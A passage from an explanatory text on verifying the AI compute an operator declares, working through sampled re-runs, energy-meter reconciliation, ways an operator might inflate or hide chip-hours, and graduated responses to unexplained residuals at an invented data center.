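The operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes network taps that send the verifier a short digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The operator keeps the traffic. When the verifier asks for a particular piece, the operator must produce data that match the fingerprint, and computers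 in a sealed room at the site repeat the calculation. The results leave the room only if separate computers trusted by each side agree on them.

A fairly small sample is enough. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding a problem if 1 percent of the records are false. Suppose the operator divides its 27 million busy hours into 270,000 blocks of 100 chip-hours each. If 300 random blocks all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 270,000 declared hours are false. That is several times more precise than the energy estimate. The re-runs would take about 30,000 chip-hours, or 0.1 percent of the declared work. A site ten times as large would need no more checks. These figures assume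 that every check of a false record reveals the problem.

An exact match is hard to get because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Cankaya argues that the operator can solve this by recording the chip model, the software, the exact model weights, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference.

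A successful re-run shows that the work produced the declared result, but the operator could still exaggerate how long the work took. Suppose every block it declared as 100 chip-hours needed only 90. All the results would be reproducible, and the operator would have 2.7 million chip-hours to use for something else. If the hidden work drew the same power, the energy total would also match.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate declared computing. An operator could submit nearly the same job more than once, add to the code calculations that it never ran, or declare inference whose answers it could predict without running the model. The verifier can search for duplicates and require intermediate results as well as final answers. The added calculations are probably the hardest to detect, because the verifier would have to analyze the code.

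The verifier should therefore time the re-run on the same type of chip and credit the operator only with the hours the work needs. Honest operators will sometimes need more hours, for example after a failed run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help them reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. Batch sizes also help, since they indicate how fully the chips were occupied.

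### Adding up the account

Each record limits a different part of the declaration.

| Evidence | What it limits | Result at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Hours the listed chips could supply | 36 million |
| Site meter with assumed power figures | Busy hours | 23.7 to 31.2 million |
| Meters on computing equipment, with calibration | Busy hours | 25.8 to 28.2 million |
| 300 re-run blocks, all correct | Declared hours that are false | At most about 0.27 million, with 95 percent confidence |
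| Job logs and bills | Customer hours | 17 to 19 million |

Re-running declared work limits how much the operator could have invented, but it cannot detect undeclared work, which appears in no record. The meter and the inventory limit how much work the operator could have left out.

If the rule only bans large training runs, the operator may not have to explain how some chips were used. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still serve text but cannot take part efficiently in a large training run. If 30,000 of the site's chips were connected this way, the operator would have to account for only the other 20,000, or 14.4 million available chip-hours. The limits would not show whether customers or researchers used the chips, and better methods for training across slow connections could make the limits less effective.

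Cankaya is skeptical of relying on totals at all, arguing that figures such as total training operations or the split between training and inference would not be enough to catch covert AI development. The example supports this concern, since even the better energy estimate leaves room for 1.2 million hidden chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the H100 rate used earlier. However, nobody has yet built a complete system of the network taps and sealed rooms that Cankaya proposes, whereas meters, inventories and invoices already exist.

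### When a residual appears

The verifier and the operator should agree in advance on how large a residual is acceptable and what happens if one exceeds that limit. Cankaya warns that the checks lose much of their deterrent effect if the operator can dismiss every discrepancy as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Trial months would show which errors occur at honest sites.

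At the invented site, the improved measurements justify a monthly limit of about 1.2 gigawatt-hours on the residual for the computing equipment. The verifier should still record smaller residuals. If the meters read 0.8 gigawatt-hours too high every month, no single month would exceed the limit, but the excess would represent 9.6 million chip-hours over a year. Random errors would all be on the high side for twelve months only once in about 4,000 years. A faulty calibration could easily produce the same pattern, so the verifier should repeat the calibration before accusing anyone.

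Suppose the meter shows that the computing equipment used 40.3 gigawatt-hours instead of the expected 37.8. The extra 2.5 gigawatt-hours could have several causes, which would appear in different places.

| Possible cause | Amount needed to explain 2.5 GWh | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work on listed chips | 2.5 million chip-hours | Racks that the operator declared idle |
| Undeclared chips | About 2,700, busy all month | Racks and circuits missing from the inventory |
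| Higher busy draw than the calibration found | 1.39 kW instead of 1.30 | All busy racks, roughly in proportion to their work |
| More storage or ordinary servers | 3.5 MW, running all month | Racks without accelerators |

The verifier should first find out where and when the extra electricity was used, then ask the operator for the job logs of those racks. If every busy rack drew about 7 percent more than expected, the jobs or power settings most likely changed, and a new calibration can test this. If racks that the operator declared idle drew full power for ten nights, the operator has to explain what those racks were doing. Re-running more of the declared work would help little, because the records would not include hidden work.

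Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms-control agreements. It could then concentrate its inspections on the suspicious halls, and later demand access to information that the agreement normally protects. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator turn off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A shutdown would be very expensive for the operator but easy for the verifier to confirm, because the site's 50,000 chips draw 15 megawatts even when all are idle and almost nothing when off.

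Until the operator explains the extra energy, the verifier could count it as work that the rule restricts. Adding 2.5 million hours of research to the declaration would lower the customer share from 70.4 to 64.4 percent, giving the operator a good reason to find the cause quickly. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator cannot avoid punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

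If the computing equipment used only 35.3 gigawatt-hours, too little for the declared chip-hours, the operator may have invented 2.5 million of them. If it did, and declared them all as customer serving, the true customer share was 67 percent.

An unmetered generator supplying 3.5 megawatts all month would also explain the whole shortfall, and a larger one could power undeclared work as well. The verifier should therefore check the cables, generators and utility records before concluding that the operator did less computing than it declared.

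The shortfall could also have a harmless explanation. The operator may have lowered the chips' power limit, which would explain the shortfall if busy chips drew 1.21 kilowatts instead of 1.30. It may also have switched off unused chips that the verifier assumed were idling. To account for the whole shortfall, those chips would have to have been off for 8.3 million of the 9 million idle hours, which rack meters would clearly show.

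If none of these explanations holds, the verifier should re-run more of the declared work. Inventing 2.5 million hours would make about 9 percent of the declared blocks false, so 31 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false block. The verifier should check customer jobs especially closely, because invented hours are most useful to the operator there. If the results are correct but the re-runs consistently take less time than declared, the operator has probably exaggerated the hours, and the verifier should reduce the declared total to match.
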